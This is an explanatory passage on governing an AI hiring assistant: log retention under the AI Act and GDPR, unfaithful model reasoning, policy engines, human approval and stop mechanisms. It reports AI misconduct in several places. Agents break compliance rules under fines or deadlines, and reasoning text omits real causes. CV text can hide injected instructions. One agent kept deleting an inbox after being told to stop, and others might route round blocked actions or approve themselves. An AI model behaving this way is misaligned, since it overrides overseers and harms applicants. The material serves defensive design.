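Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the assistant, the company will have to keep its logs for a minimum time. Article 19 covers providers and Article 26 covers deployers, and the company is both. Each must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Both articles single out data protection law here. (The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to technical documentation, not to logs.)

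Storing the logs costs very little. The assistant makes 120,000 entries a month, or 720,000 in six months. At 2 kilobytes each, they take up about 1.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storing the full text of every conversation would also be cheap. If half of the entries are model calls and each includes another 30 kilobytes of text, the total rises to about 12 gigabytes.

The GDPR sets the harder limit, because it requires the company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete it on time. A log with full conversations contains a copy of the text of every applicant's CV, which the nightly deletion job and its test must also cover. A developer can create that copy accidentally by switching on content recording to investigate a bug and forgetting to switch it off.

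The two periods can also conflict. Suppose a vacancy closes on 31 March and the assistant sends a rejection on 20 April. The company's own rule requires it to delete the CV at the end of September, but the Act requires it to keep the log entry for the email until at least 20 October. The company can comply with both rules if the entry contains only the application number, the score and the versions of the software and model, but not if it contains the CV's text.

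An applicant can also ask the company to erase their data before the six months are over. The GDPR makes an exception for data that the law requires the company to keep, so the company can probably refuse to delete the basic log entry. It has a much weaker case for keeping a copy of the CV that didn't need to be in the log.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one. A common solution is to keep the personal text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, so that the company can delete the text and leave the chain intact. However, someone can still work out a short value from its hash. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone with the hash can hash them all and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the value before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the text.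 When the company removes whole months from the start of the log, it has to keep the last deleted entry's hash so that an auditor can still check the first remaining entry.

*halo-record* also stores a hash and a redacted summary of inputs instead of the raw inputs. According to Zorz, it redacts text that matches patterns typical of passwords and personal data. This can work well for phone numbers, but a sentence about two years spent caring for a parent has no such pattern and might remain in the summary.

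Even a minimal log contains personal data about applicants and also about staff, since it records which recruiter overturned which rejection. The company should decide who may read it and for what purpose. When a complaint arrives, the company should exempt the relevant entries and the applicant's CV from deletion.

### Coding agents and log statements

An AI coding agent may well write the code that adds the company's own fields to the log. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents in 81 open-source repositories. It looked at the logging statements that agents put into ordinary software, not at records of the agents' own behaviour.

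The researchers could see written instructions for 1,308 of the pull requests, either in the task description or in a file of standing instructions for agents. Only 61 of these pull requests (4.7%) had an instruction about logging. The paper reports that agents failed to comply with 67% of logging requests, but that figure appears to rest on 15 requests in task descriptions, 10 of which were not met. Across both sources, agents did not follow 41 of the 49 requests to add or change logging (84%). However, 36 of those 49 came from the standing instructions, which some agents may never have loaded.

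Precise wording didn't seem to help, as agents fulfilled only 3 of the 11 task requests that named particular files, log levels or tools. Overall, 14.8% of pull requests with a logging instruction changed the logging, compared with 20.8% of those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. People later made 72.5% of the corrections to the agents' log statements, usually without mentioning the problem in review.

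Ouatiti and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce logging with automatic checks that block code without it. A missing log statement rarely makes a program fail, so ordinary tests don't catch it, and reviewers easily overlook it. The 67% figure is based on small numbers, and the models studied included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Newer agents may follow instructions much better, but this would not help in the more than 95% of cases where nobody gave an instruction. The argument for automatic checks seems strong in those cases.

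The hiring company's test for 12 entries with seven filled fields is a check of this kind, and it works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A framework that opens a span for every tool call helps even more, because nobody has to remember to log the call. Neither the test nor the framework can show whether an entry is useful to the person who reads it later.

### The model's written reasoning

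Many language models write out some reasoning before they return a tool call. For application 4,117, that reasoning might have included the phrase "limited recent experience with payroll software". An auditor investigating a complaint would want to read it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes decision journals that store an agent's reasoning with its inputs, the rules that applied and the resulting action. The paper illustrates the journals with an email agent but doesn't evaluate them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that reasoning needs its own record because nobody can generally reconstruct it faithfully later from the program's saved state.

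A company that wants to keep a model's reasoning text has good reason to save it when the model produces it, but experiments suggest that the text often leaves out real causes of the model's action. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

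Reasoning text is probably more reliable for hard problems. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. But a model can score a CV without writing out any reasoning, so the text may not reflect how it reached the score. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones could be better or worse.

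The text is still useful to an auditor. If the reasoning for application 4,117 mentions the career gap as a weakness, that is fairly good evidence that the gap counted against the applicant, but leaving it out is very little evidence that it didn't. The company can learn more by running the application repeatedly with and without the gap. If removing the gap raises the average score from 41 to 60 while the reasoning mentions only payroll software, the reasoning has left out an important cause.

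An auditor can do without the model's written reasoning. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, arguing that auditors can assess a system against set criteria even if nobody can explain how it works inside. For the hiring assistant, the inputs, actions and versions in the log provide most of the evidence for such an assessment, so it makes sense to leave reasoning out of the required fields. If the company does keep the reasoning, it should label it as text the model wrote, store it separately with tighter access, and put only its hash in the chain.

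The company should also consider the privacy risk of keeping the model's reasoning. Reasoning about a CV can contain guesses about an applicant's health, age or family that appear nowhere else in the company's files. Some suppliers return only a summary of the reasoning, which is weaker evidence and can still contain these guesses. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, so a rejected applicant who asks for it may well be entitled to the reasoning, including an explanation for the rejection that may not be the true one.

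## Enforcing rules while an agent runs

A log can show that the hiring assistant rejected someone without a recruiter's review, but by then the applicant has received the rejection email. To prevent this, the company needs a control that acts before the email goes out. It could write an instruction in the assistant's prompt, limit the assistant's tools, or scan its emails. It could also run every proposed action through a policy engine, a program that checks the action against formal rules and returns a verdict such as allow, deny or escalate. Engineers call such rules policy as code.

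| Control | What it examines | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | Nothing, though it makes violations rarer | The model requests the action anyway |
| Permission list | The agent and the name of the tool | The agent never uses a tool outside the list | The agent misuses a permitted tool |
| Content filter | The text of one input or output | Text matching an exact pattern never passes | The harm doesn't show in the text, or the filter misjudges it |
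| Policy engine | The agent, its earlier steps, the proposed action and other recorded facts | No action that breaks a written rule goes ahead, if every action passes through the engine and the facts are correct | The rules are wrong or incomplete |

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction is the easiest control to add, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. In the prompt, they told the assistant to keep costs down and mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The assistant had to choose one of five toner cartridge vendors. The two with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the three without it charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered sooner. The researchers ran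 each combination of model and conditions 25 times and counted how often the model recommended a certified vendor.

When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified vendors and didn't mention penalties, 10 of the 12 models always complied. The researchers then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the exact price difference between the cheapest certified and uncertified vendors. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. In both cases, the fine seems to have acted as a price for breaking the rule. Across all wordings and fine levels, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

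Time pressure had the largest effect. When the prompt stated the regulation as a neutral fact with a small fine, and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. The researchers then told the models to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance returned to 100%, but no other model's rose above 45%.

These percentages don't transfer directly to the hiring assistant. Most of the models were open-weight, none is among today's strongest, and they only recommended a vendor rather than placing an order. With 25 runs, each figure is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. But a recruiter might easily tell the assistant that the rejections have to go out by five o'clock, and the company could lose compliance by switching models, even if the prompt stayed the same.

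Applicants can also interfere with instructions. Microsoft points out that a prompt instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as documents that an attacker may have written. An applicant could use white text on a white background to hide a line in a CV telling the assistant that a recruiter has already approved the application.

### Permission lists and content filters

A permission list is reliable because it doesn't depend on what the model returns. If the list doesn't include an email tool, the framework won't run one, whatever the CV contains. But the hiring assistant needs email to acknowledge applications and invite people to interviews. The company could replace the general email tool with one that only sends a fixed acknowledgement and another that only sends a fixed invitation. This would be an improvement, but an ordinary permission list still can't express a condition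 such as "only after a review".

A content filter examines text, for example by searching for the format of a national insurance number or using a trained classifier to detect insults. A filter could stop a rejection email that comments on an applicant's appearance, but it couldn't detect that no recruiter had reviewed the email, because the wording may be the same either way. A classifier also makes mistakes, so the company can estimate how often it works but can't rely on it in every case.

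Small error rates add up over an agent's run. Suppose that, with instructions and filters in place, each step has a 1% chance of a violation that nobody detects. If the 12 steps are independent, the chance of at least one such violation in an application is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114, or 11.4%.

That is about 1,140 of the company's 10,000 applications a month. Reducing the violation rate per step to 0.1% would lower the total to about 120. The steps may not be independent, since one CV with hidden text could cause several violations in the same run. The violations would then be concentrated in fewer applications, as few as 1% in the extreme case.

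### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the company lets the assistant open a restricted file of staff salaries to check whether an applicant's pay expectations are realistic. Opening the file and emailing an applicant are each fine on their own, but emailing an applicant after opening the file is risky because the salaries are now in the text the model uses to write the email.

| Steps so far | Proposed action | Permission list | Rule that uses earlier steps |
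|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open the salary file | Allow | Allow |
| Opened the CV | Email the applicant | Allow | Allow |
| Emailed the applicant | Open the salary file | Allow | Allow |
| Opened the salary file | Email the applicant | Allow | Deny |

A permission list doesn't depend on earlier steps, so it must allow both emails the assistant proposes or block both. The company can either block every email or accept the risk of a leak.

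Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of this problem. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where A is the agent's identity, P is its execution path so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ (sigma) is the state of the organisation, meaning relevant facts from outside this agent's path. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can recalculate any past decision.

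A permission list is a special case in which the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. A prompt instruction makes some paths less likely but never evaluates a proposed action, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

When several agents work together, a policy engine needs to check the organisation's state as well as each agent's path. If one agent opens a salary file and asks another to write to an applicant, neither agent's own path contains both steps. The engine can catch this only if it keeps a shared record of which agents have received restricted data.

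Some policies give graded results. Kaptein and colleagues suggest one that scores an external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the salary file has a sensitivity of 3 on a scale of 5, the policy returns 0.6 for any later external email. The company might allow actions that score below 0.3, send those between 0.3 and 0.8 to a person, and block the rest. The engine can keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether anyone has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

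The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. All three researchers are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a policy engine. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the scores, so a result of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of a violation. Calibration would require many recorded paths that people had labelled as violations or not. It matters less for most practical policies, which return only 0 or 1. The argument about permission lists rests on logic and doesn't need an experiment, but the paper gives no evidence of how often such an engine would stop real violations or block harmless work.

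A policy engine also has to be impossible to skip. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the engine itself and might fail to, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through the engine before it runs. An agent that can write and run its own code might get around even an enforced check, for example by writing a script that contacts the email server directly. The hiring assistant has a fixed set of tools and can't run code, so the check is much easier to enforce.

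### Rego, Cedar and AgentSpec

Companies already use policy engines to control which employees and programs can access which data. *Brain API* (2026) names Open Policy Agent and Cedar as two widely used examples. Open Policy Agent's language, Rego, takes structured data as input and can return a verdict along with other information, such as a reason. Cedar is more restricted. Its rules permit or forbid an action on a resource, and "when" and "unless" add conditions. *RAISE* (2026) explains that Cedar denies a request unless at least one applicable rule permits it. Forgetting to write a permit rule therefore blocks a useful action rather than allowing a harmful one.

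Researchers have also designed rule languages specifically for agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes one in which each rule has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer the agent is about to make. The check is a condition, such as the recipient not being a family member. The enforcement is what the program does if the condition is met. It can stop the agent, ask the user, take a preset action or have the model reconsider. The researchers built this on LangChain, where their code runs before each action, after each result and at the end of the task.

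The paper tests handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. The first test gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe code, which matches these counts if two categories are excluded. In those two categories, the agent tried to run code 58 times, but the code did not contain the fault it had been asked to produce. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

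The researchers tested a household robot agent on ten categories of hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category, and with them it completed none. The rules also reduced its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in every 13 it would otherwise have completed. A self-driving system with the rules obeyed the law every time in eight scenarios that had led to traffic violations.

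These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The experiments show that such a language can express useful rules and that the program enforces them. They provide much less evidence about risks that nobody anticipated. Evaluating the conditions was also fast, averaging 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds.

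Newer systems track earlier steps more systematically. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that turns a policy into an automaton, a model with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. For the salary file, the automaton could have two states, "not opened" and "opened", and allow emails only in the first. The engine checks each proposed tool call against the current state and updates the state after the call finishes.

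### The Agent Control Specification

A Rego or Cedar rule can specify whether the assistant may send an email, but other code has to call the policy engine at the right moment, give it the facts and act on the result. Each agent framework does this differently, so a company that uses three frameworks may have to write the same control three times. Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification in June as a common way to connect agents to policy engines.

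Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight interception points, which are places in an agent's loop where a check can run. The descriptions below follow its documentation, with examples for the hiring assistant.

| Interception point | When the check runs | Possible use in the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Refuse to start with an unapproved prompt |
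| `input` | After the program assembles the incoming request | Flag a CV that contains hidden text |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives the prompt | Remove dates of birth |
| `post_model_call` | After the model returns its output | Warn if the output requests two tools at once |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Hold a rejection email that has no review |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | Label the contents of the salary file as restricted |
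| `output` | Before the final answer goes out | Remove other applicants' names |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Warn if the assistant saved no score |

A configuration file, which Microsoft calls a manifest, states which policy applies at each point. At every check, the policy receives input in the same format, with up to five parts. For the email to application 4,117, these would be:

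- the interception point, `pre_tool_call`;
- the item to check, which is the email's address and text;
- a snapshot of the situation, such as the steps so far and any recorded reviews;
- annotations, which are results from classifiers or other services that ran beforehand;
- information about the tool, such as its name and the most sensitive data it may handle.

The policy returns one of five verdicts. "Allow" lets the action go ahead, "warn" lets it go ahead but records a warning, and "deny" blocks it. "Escalate" sends it to a person for approval. "Transform" replaces the item with a changed version, such as an email with a phone number removed. The specification's own program only makes the decision, so the software that runs the agent, which the documentation calls the host, has to carry it out.

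That program fails closed, meaning it blocks an action when it can't complete the check. If the policy crashes or returns something invalid, the verdict is "deny". According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* page, these denials carry a reserved reason code, so a company can tell from its logs whether a rule or a fault stopped an email. An "escalate" verdict also blocks the action if no approval system is available.

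The program keeps no memory between checks, so an auditor who has the snapshot, the manifest and any classifier results can repeat a decision and get the same verdict. But this also means the host must supply the history. If a developer forgot to include earlier steps in the snapshot, a carelessly written rule about the salary file would allow every email, because the snapshot would have no record of anyone opening the file. Failing closed wouldn't help, because no error occurs. The rule needs an extra line that denies the action if the history is missing.

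Microsoft's announcement shows one manifest producing the same verdict in a Python program and a Node.js program. This would help a company that changes frameworks, but the specification is still in public preview and its details may change.

### A rule for rejection emails

The company's rule for rejection emails could look like this in pseudocode, which is a readable outline of a program:

```
RULE hold_rejection_email
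AT pre_tool_call, WHEN the tool is "send an email":

    if email.text matches the receipt or invitation template:
        ALLOW

    review = latest review in the snapshot for this application

    if review exists
       and review.decision is "reject"
       and review.reviewer is an authorised recruiter
       and review.email_hash equals hash(email.address, email.text)
       and review.used is false:
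        ALLOW

    otherwise:
        ESCALATE to the recruiter for this vacancy

IF any part of this check cannot run:
    DENY
```

Suppose the assistant has scored application 4,117 and the model requests a rejection email. The framework pauses before running the email tool and sends the snapshot to the policy engine. The email isn't a receipt or an invitation, and the snapshot contains no review, so the verdict is "escalate". The recruiter reads the application and the draft, agrees with the rejection, and records a review. When the assistant tries again, the rule allows the email. If the review database is offline, the rule denies the email and the applicant has to wait, which is usually better than an unreviewed rejection.

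The rule holds every email for review unless it matches one of two harmless templates. It doesn't rely on the model to identify rejections, because the model could be wrong or a CV could mislead it. The hash ties the review to one address and one text, so the assistant can't get approval for one email and then send another.

The `review.used` line prevents the assistant from sending the same rejection twice. *NOMOS* (2026) similarly allows each confirmation to be used only once. The host has to mark the review as used because the Agent Control Specification keeps no memory.

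The assistant must also be unable to create a review itself. If one of its tools can write to the review database, the model could mistakenly record its own approval and satisfy the rule. NOMOS limits this risk by taking its facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's messages. The company should accept reviews only from a system in which recruiters log in themselves. Even then, the rule establishes only that an authorised person recorded a review, and a recruiter can do that without reading the CV.

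### The Agent Governance Toolkit

The Agent Control Specification is now part of a larger open-source project, the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages, including a policy engine, a system for establishing agents' identities and an emergency switch for stopping an agent. The policy engine accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a simple format for settings files.

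The toolkit attaches to other frameworks at the places where they already let developers add code. In LangChain these are callbacks, functions that the framework runs when a certain event happens. In the Microsoft Agent Framework they are middleware, a series of functions that each action passes through. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a bank's loan assistant with three tools: checking a credit score, looking up loan rates and approving a small loan. One piece of middleware allows only the first two. The model can still request a loan approval, but the toolkit blocks the request. The developer adds the middleware in a few lines of code, without rewriting the tools or the prompt.

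Microsoft says the policy engine takes less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of checks. At that speed, checking all 12 steps of an application would add about a millisecond to a run that takes half a minute. The 0.1-millisecond figure covers only evaluating the rules. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* page gives 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange between agents on different machines, mostly for checking identities and sending data over the network. Either delay is small compared with a model call of about three seconds.

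Microsoft also claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list of dangers for AI agents. "Address" seems to mean that the toolkit has at least one feature aimed at each risk. One of the risks is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. Microsoft matches this to a classifier that looks for dangerous intentions. But Microsoft says on its limitations page that the toolkit doesn't detect when instructions hidden in a document corrupt an agent's reasoning, which is a common way to hijack an agent's goal.

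According to the same page, the toolkit doesn't detect when a series of individually permitted actions is harmful as a whole. The page gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post messages, and can therefore post the customer list in a public channel. The salary file poses the same problem. The Agent Control Specification can handle such cases if the host includes earlier steps in the snapshot and someone writes a rule that uses them. A company should therefore test such combinations of actions in the version it installs instead of assuming that the toolkit covers them.

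By default, the toolkit denies an action if a rule causes an error, but it allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules. Microsoft describes a developer who adds the toolkit but forgets the rule files, so the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although no rules apply. The hiring company should use the toolkit's strict mode, which denies any action that a rule doesn't explicitly allow.

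### Mistakes in the rules

A policy engine enforces whatever rules it is given, including bad ones. Good rules take time to write, so researchers have tried having language models write them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. This would mean that almost all the actions the rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous actions. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the recall figure. In driving, the rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

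Some of o1's rules were too narrow. Some protected the system files that appeared in the examples but not similar files elsewhere, and one against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. Other rules were too broad, including one that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

The model dates from 2024, and current models probably write better rules, but recent systems still include a step for fixing mistakes. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model writes code that checks a customer-service agent's actions. The system runs this code on past cases and shows the model the violations the code reports, so that the model can fix any bugs. One typical bug treated the error message "User not found" as a user's record. The hiring company's rule could fail the same way by treating the message "No review found" as a review. The checks on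 the decision and the reviewer would probably catch this mistake, which is a good reason to include several conditions.

Some requirements can't become rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates a 56-point policy for a medical agent into Cedar, but leaves out the points that would have required judging the meaning of a text. A rule that every rejection must be respectful would have the same problem. The company could add a classifier's opinion to the policy's input, but the verdict would then be only as reliable as the classifier. The paper's rules also allow every action by default and forbid specific ones, which reverses Cedar's usual approach, so the agent can do anything the rules leave out.

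Microsoft's sample rules for the toolkit cover common attacks, but *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) warns that no built-in set is exhaustive and that companies must review and adapt the rules before use. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly cautions that formal rules give a program a specification to run but don't prove that the policy is complete. It recommends several kinds of test, including mutation tests, in which a developer damages a rule to see whether the other tests fail. For example, the developer could delete the line that checks whether the reviewer is an authorised recruiter. If every test still passes, none of them covers a review by an unauthorised person.

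### Rules that block legitimate work

Blocking every action would prevent every violation but make the agent useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore describe the aim as getting as much useful work as possible from all of an organisation's agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a set limit. Someone has to choose that limit, and under a stricter one, the rules usually block more harmless actions.

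False alarms add up over 12 steps just as missed violations do. If the steps are independent and the rules wrongly stop 1% of them, the rules will interrupt 11.4% of applications. Recruiters who face 1,140 pointless interruptions a month may start approving everything or ask for the rules to be switched off. In AgentSpec's experiment with the coding agent, people inspected the 333 programs that the rules had flagged and let 58 run because they were harmless.

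The rule about the salary file would also cause false alarms. It blocks any email after the assistant has opened the file, even one that only thanks the applicant, because it doesn't check whether the email contains the salaries. The company could instead let the assistant use a tool that checks whether the applicant's expected pay is within range and returns only "yes" or "no". The salaries would then never enter the conversation, and the company wouldn't need the rule.

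Rules can also interfere with one another. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…,

which gives the probability that an action violates at least one of them if the violations are independent. Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 0.49. If the company sends anything above 0.3 to a recruiter, a person will have to check an action that none of the policies would have flagged by itself. Adding a policy can never lower the score, so a company with a hundred mild policies could end up blocking almost everything.

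When a rule blocks an action, an explanation can help the agent continue. NOMOS returns an error that names the rule and quotes the sentence of the written policy behind it. The model can then try something permitted, such as requesting a review, but it might also find another way to do what the rule forbids. If the assistant could also create calendar entries, it might put the rejection in the notes of an invitation. The company therefore needs to apply the rule to every tool that can send text to an applicant.

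Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a flag-only mode first, in which the engine records its verdicts without acting on them. The hiring company could do this for a month, review every action the rule would have stopped, and correct the rule before enforcing it. It should keep an older control in place during the trial, since flag-only mode doesn't block any actions. It should also version the rules along with the rest of the assistant and record the version with every verdict.

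## Letting people approve, correct and stop a system

A rule that escalates the rejection email for application 4,117 to a recruiter for a decision is only useful if the recruiter can see what the assistant is about to do and can change it, refuse it or shut the assistant down. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires these abilities for high-risk systems.

### The five abilities in Article 14

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Agent frameworks help with some of these much more than others.

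| What overseers must be able to do | Framework features that help | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Traces and alerts | Documentation, training and experience |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output | None that does this directly | Training, and checks on the reviewers |
| Interpret the output correctly | Approval requests that show the proposed action | An explanation of what a score of 41 means |
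| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving, editing and rejecting | A way to put right an email that has already gone out |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pausing and cancelling | A decision about what "safe" means for this system |

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of this bias, and that it divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. The awareness requirement is weak because a warning on the approval screen might satisfy it, yet a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still agree with whatever the assistant proposes.

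The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The hiring company is both provider and deployer, so it has to do both jobs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this approach suits agents badly, because companies use agents so that people don't have to follow every step. The objection seems right about continuous supervision, but it matters less for an assistant with only one or two important actions, because a person can review just those.

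### How a framework pauses and resumes

LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK can all hold a tool call until a person has decided on it. For the email to application 4,117, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The model returns a tool call for the email tool, with an address and a text.
2. The framework finds that the call needs approval and doesn't run the tool.
3. It saves the state of the run, including the conversation so far and the pending call.
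4. The company's own program shows the proposed email to the recruiter and waits, for a minute or a week.
5. The recruiter approves, edits or rejects the email, or cancels the run.
6. Unless the recruiter has cancelled, the program loads the saved state and passes on the decision. The framework sends the email, or tells the model that the recruiter refused, and the run continues.

The current documentation shows some important differences between the three.

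| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a developer adds a pause | Calls `interrupt()` anywhere in the code, including inside a tool | Marks a tool as needing approval, always or under a condition | Supplies a `canUseTool` function, which runs if no earlier rule settles the call |
| What the reviewer sees | Whatever the developer passes on | The agent, the tool and its inputs | The tool and its inputs |
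| What the reviewer can do | Whatever the developer allows, such as approve, edit or reject | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run | Approve, edit, reject with a reason, or give a new instruction |
| Long waits | Saves the state and waits indefinitely | Saves the run as text and reloads it later | Can wait indefinitely, or exit and resume from a saved session |
| Requests from a second agent | Pauses the parent workflow too | Appear on the outer run | Depend on permissions that the second agent may inherit |

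LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns that when a paused run resumes, the node (one step in a LangGraph workflow) that paused restarts from the beginning. If the node added a note to an applicant's file before pausing, it will add the note again. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause. It also recommends checking outside facts again after a long wait, since an applicant may have withdrawn.

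In the OpenAI SDK, the weak point is the condition that triggers approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python describes an email tool that needs approval only if the subject line contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject line, so a hiring assistant with a similar condition for "rejection" could send a rejection email with the subject "Your application" without anyone reviewing it. Approving a tool for the rest of a run is also risky if the run covers 200 applicants.

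Paused runs can go out of date as well. If 200 emails are awaiting approval when the company changes its prompt or upgrades the SDK, the saved runs may not work with the new code. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with each run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript also says that the saved state includes application data, which could include text from a CV in the hiring assistant's case, so the nightly deletion job has to cover paused runs.

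The Claude Agent SDK calls the approval function, `canUseTool`, last. Anthropic lists the earlier checks, in order, as hooks (functions that the developer attaches), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules. A developer who adds the email tool to the list of allowed tools, perhaps to avoid prompts during testing, will usually also remove the recruiter's review. The TypeScript version prints a warning about this but doesn't block the calls. A check that must cover every email belongs in a hook, because hooks run even for calls that a later rule would approve.

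The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. In its advice on cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to fail closed, blocking the action, if a review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. If the hiring company does this, unapproved rejection emails will build up, and someone has to notice the growing queue.

### Why stopping is harder than pausing

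A pause comes at a point the developer chose, just before an action starts, but a stop can come at any time, even partway through an action. Suppose a recruiter notices that the assistant has misread a vacancy and is rejecting everyone without a driving licence. It has sent 140 of that day's 230 rejection emails. Shutting down the program will prevent the other 90, but if it shuts down after email 140 goes out and before the log records it, that applicant may get a second rejection when the program restarts.

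The usual way to prevent duplicate emails is to give each email a unique key, so that the email system can detect and ignore repeats. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Saving a score of 41 is idempotent, but sending an email isn't unless the email system checks the key.

Delegated work is harder to stop. If the assistant has passed the batch to a second agent, ending the assistant's loop may not stop that agent. The email server may also have already queued all 230 messages. Withdrawing the assistant's access to the email server stops either agent from sending more, but someone still has to clear the queue.

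Nobody can recall the 140 emails already sent. The company can reopen those applications and send corrections, but some applicants may have accepted other jobs by then. For irreversible actions like these, approval beforehand is far more useful than a stop button.

Telling the model to stop is also unreliable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on when told to stop. A stop button therefore has to act on the program around the model. An application built on the Claude Agent SDK can send a cancel signal during a task, according to Anthropic, but this doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

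The company therefore has to define a safe state in advance. For the hiring assistant, this could mean that no new emails go out, every score is saved in full or not at all, and the recruiters have a list of who has received which emails.

### Guarded commits

Even when an approval feature works, the assistant can do something the recruiter didn't approve. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that most systems keep an approval outside the workflow, as a click on a screen or a line in a log. A line that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify the email, the evidence Alice saw or the policy in force at the time. If the assistant also has the password for the email server, it can send the email without Alice's approval.

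Their proposal makes approval part of a transaction, meaning a series of steps that ends in an irreversible action only if certain conditions hold. Unlike a database transaction, it can't undo earlier steps. When the transaction starts, the system fixes the version of the policy and the part of the approval ledger (a record that only allows new entries) that it will use. The recruiter then reviews a fixed set of evidence, such as the CV, the vacancy, the score and the draft email, and the system stores the decision in the ledger with that evidence.

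A separate program called the commit adapter holds the only credential for sending the email. Before it sends anything, it checks four conditions:

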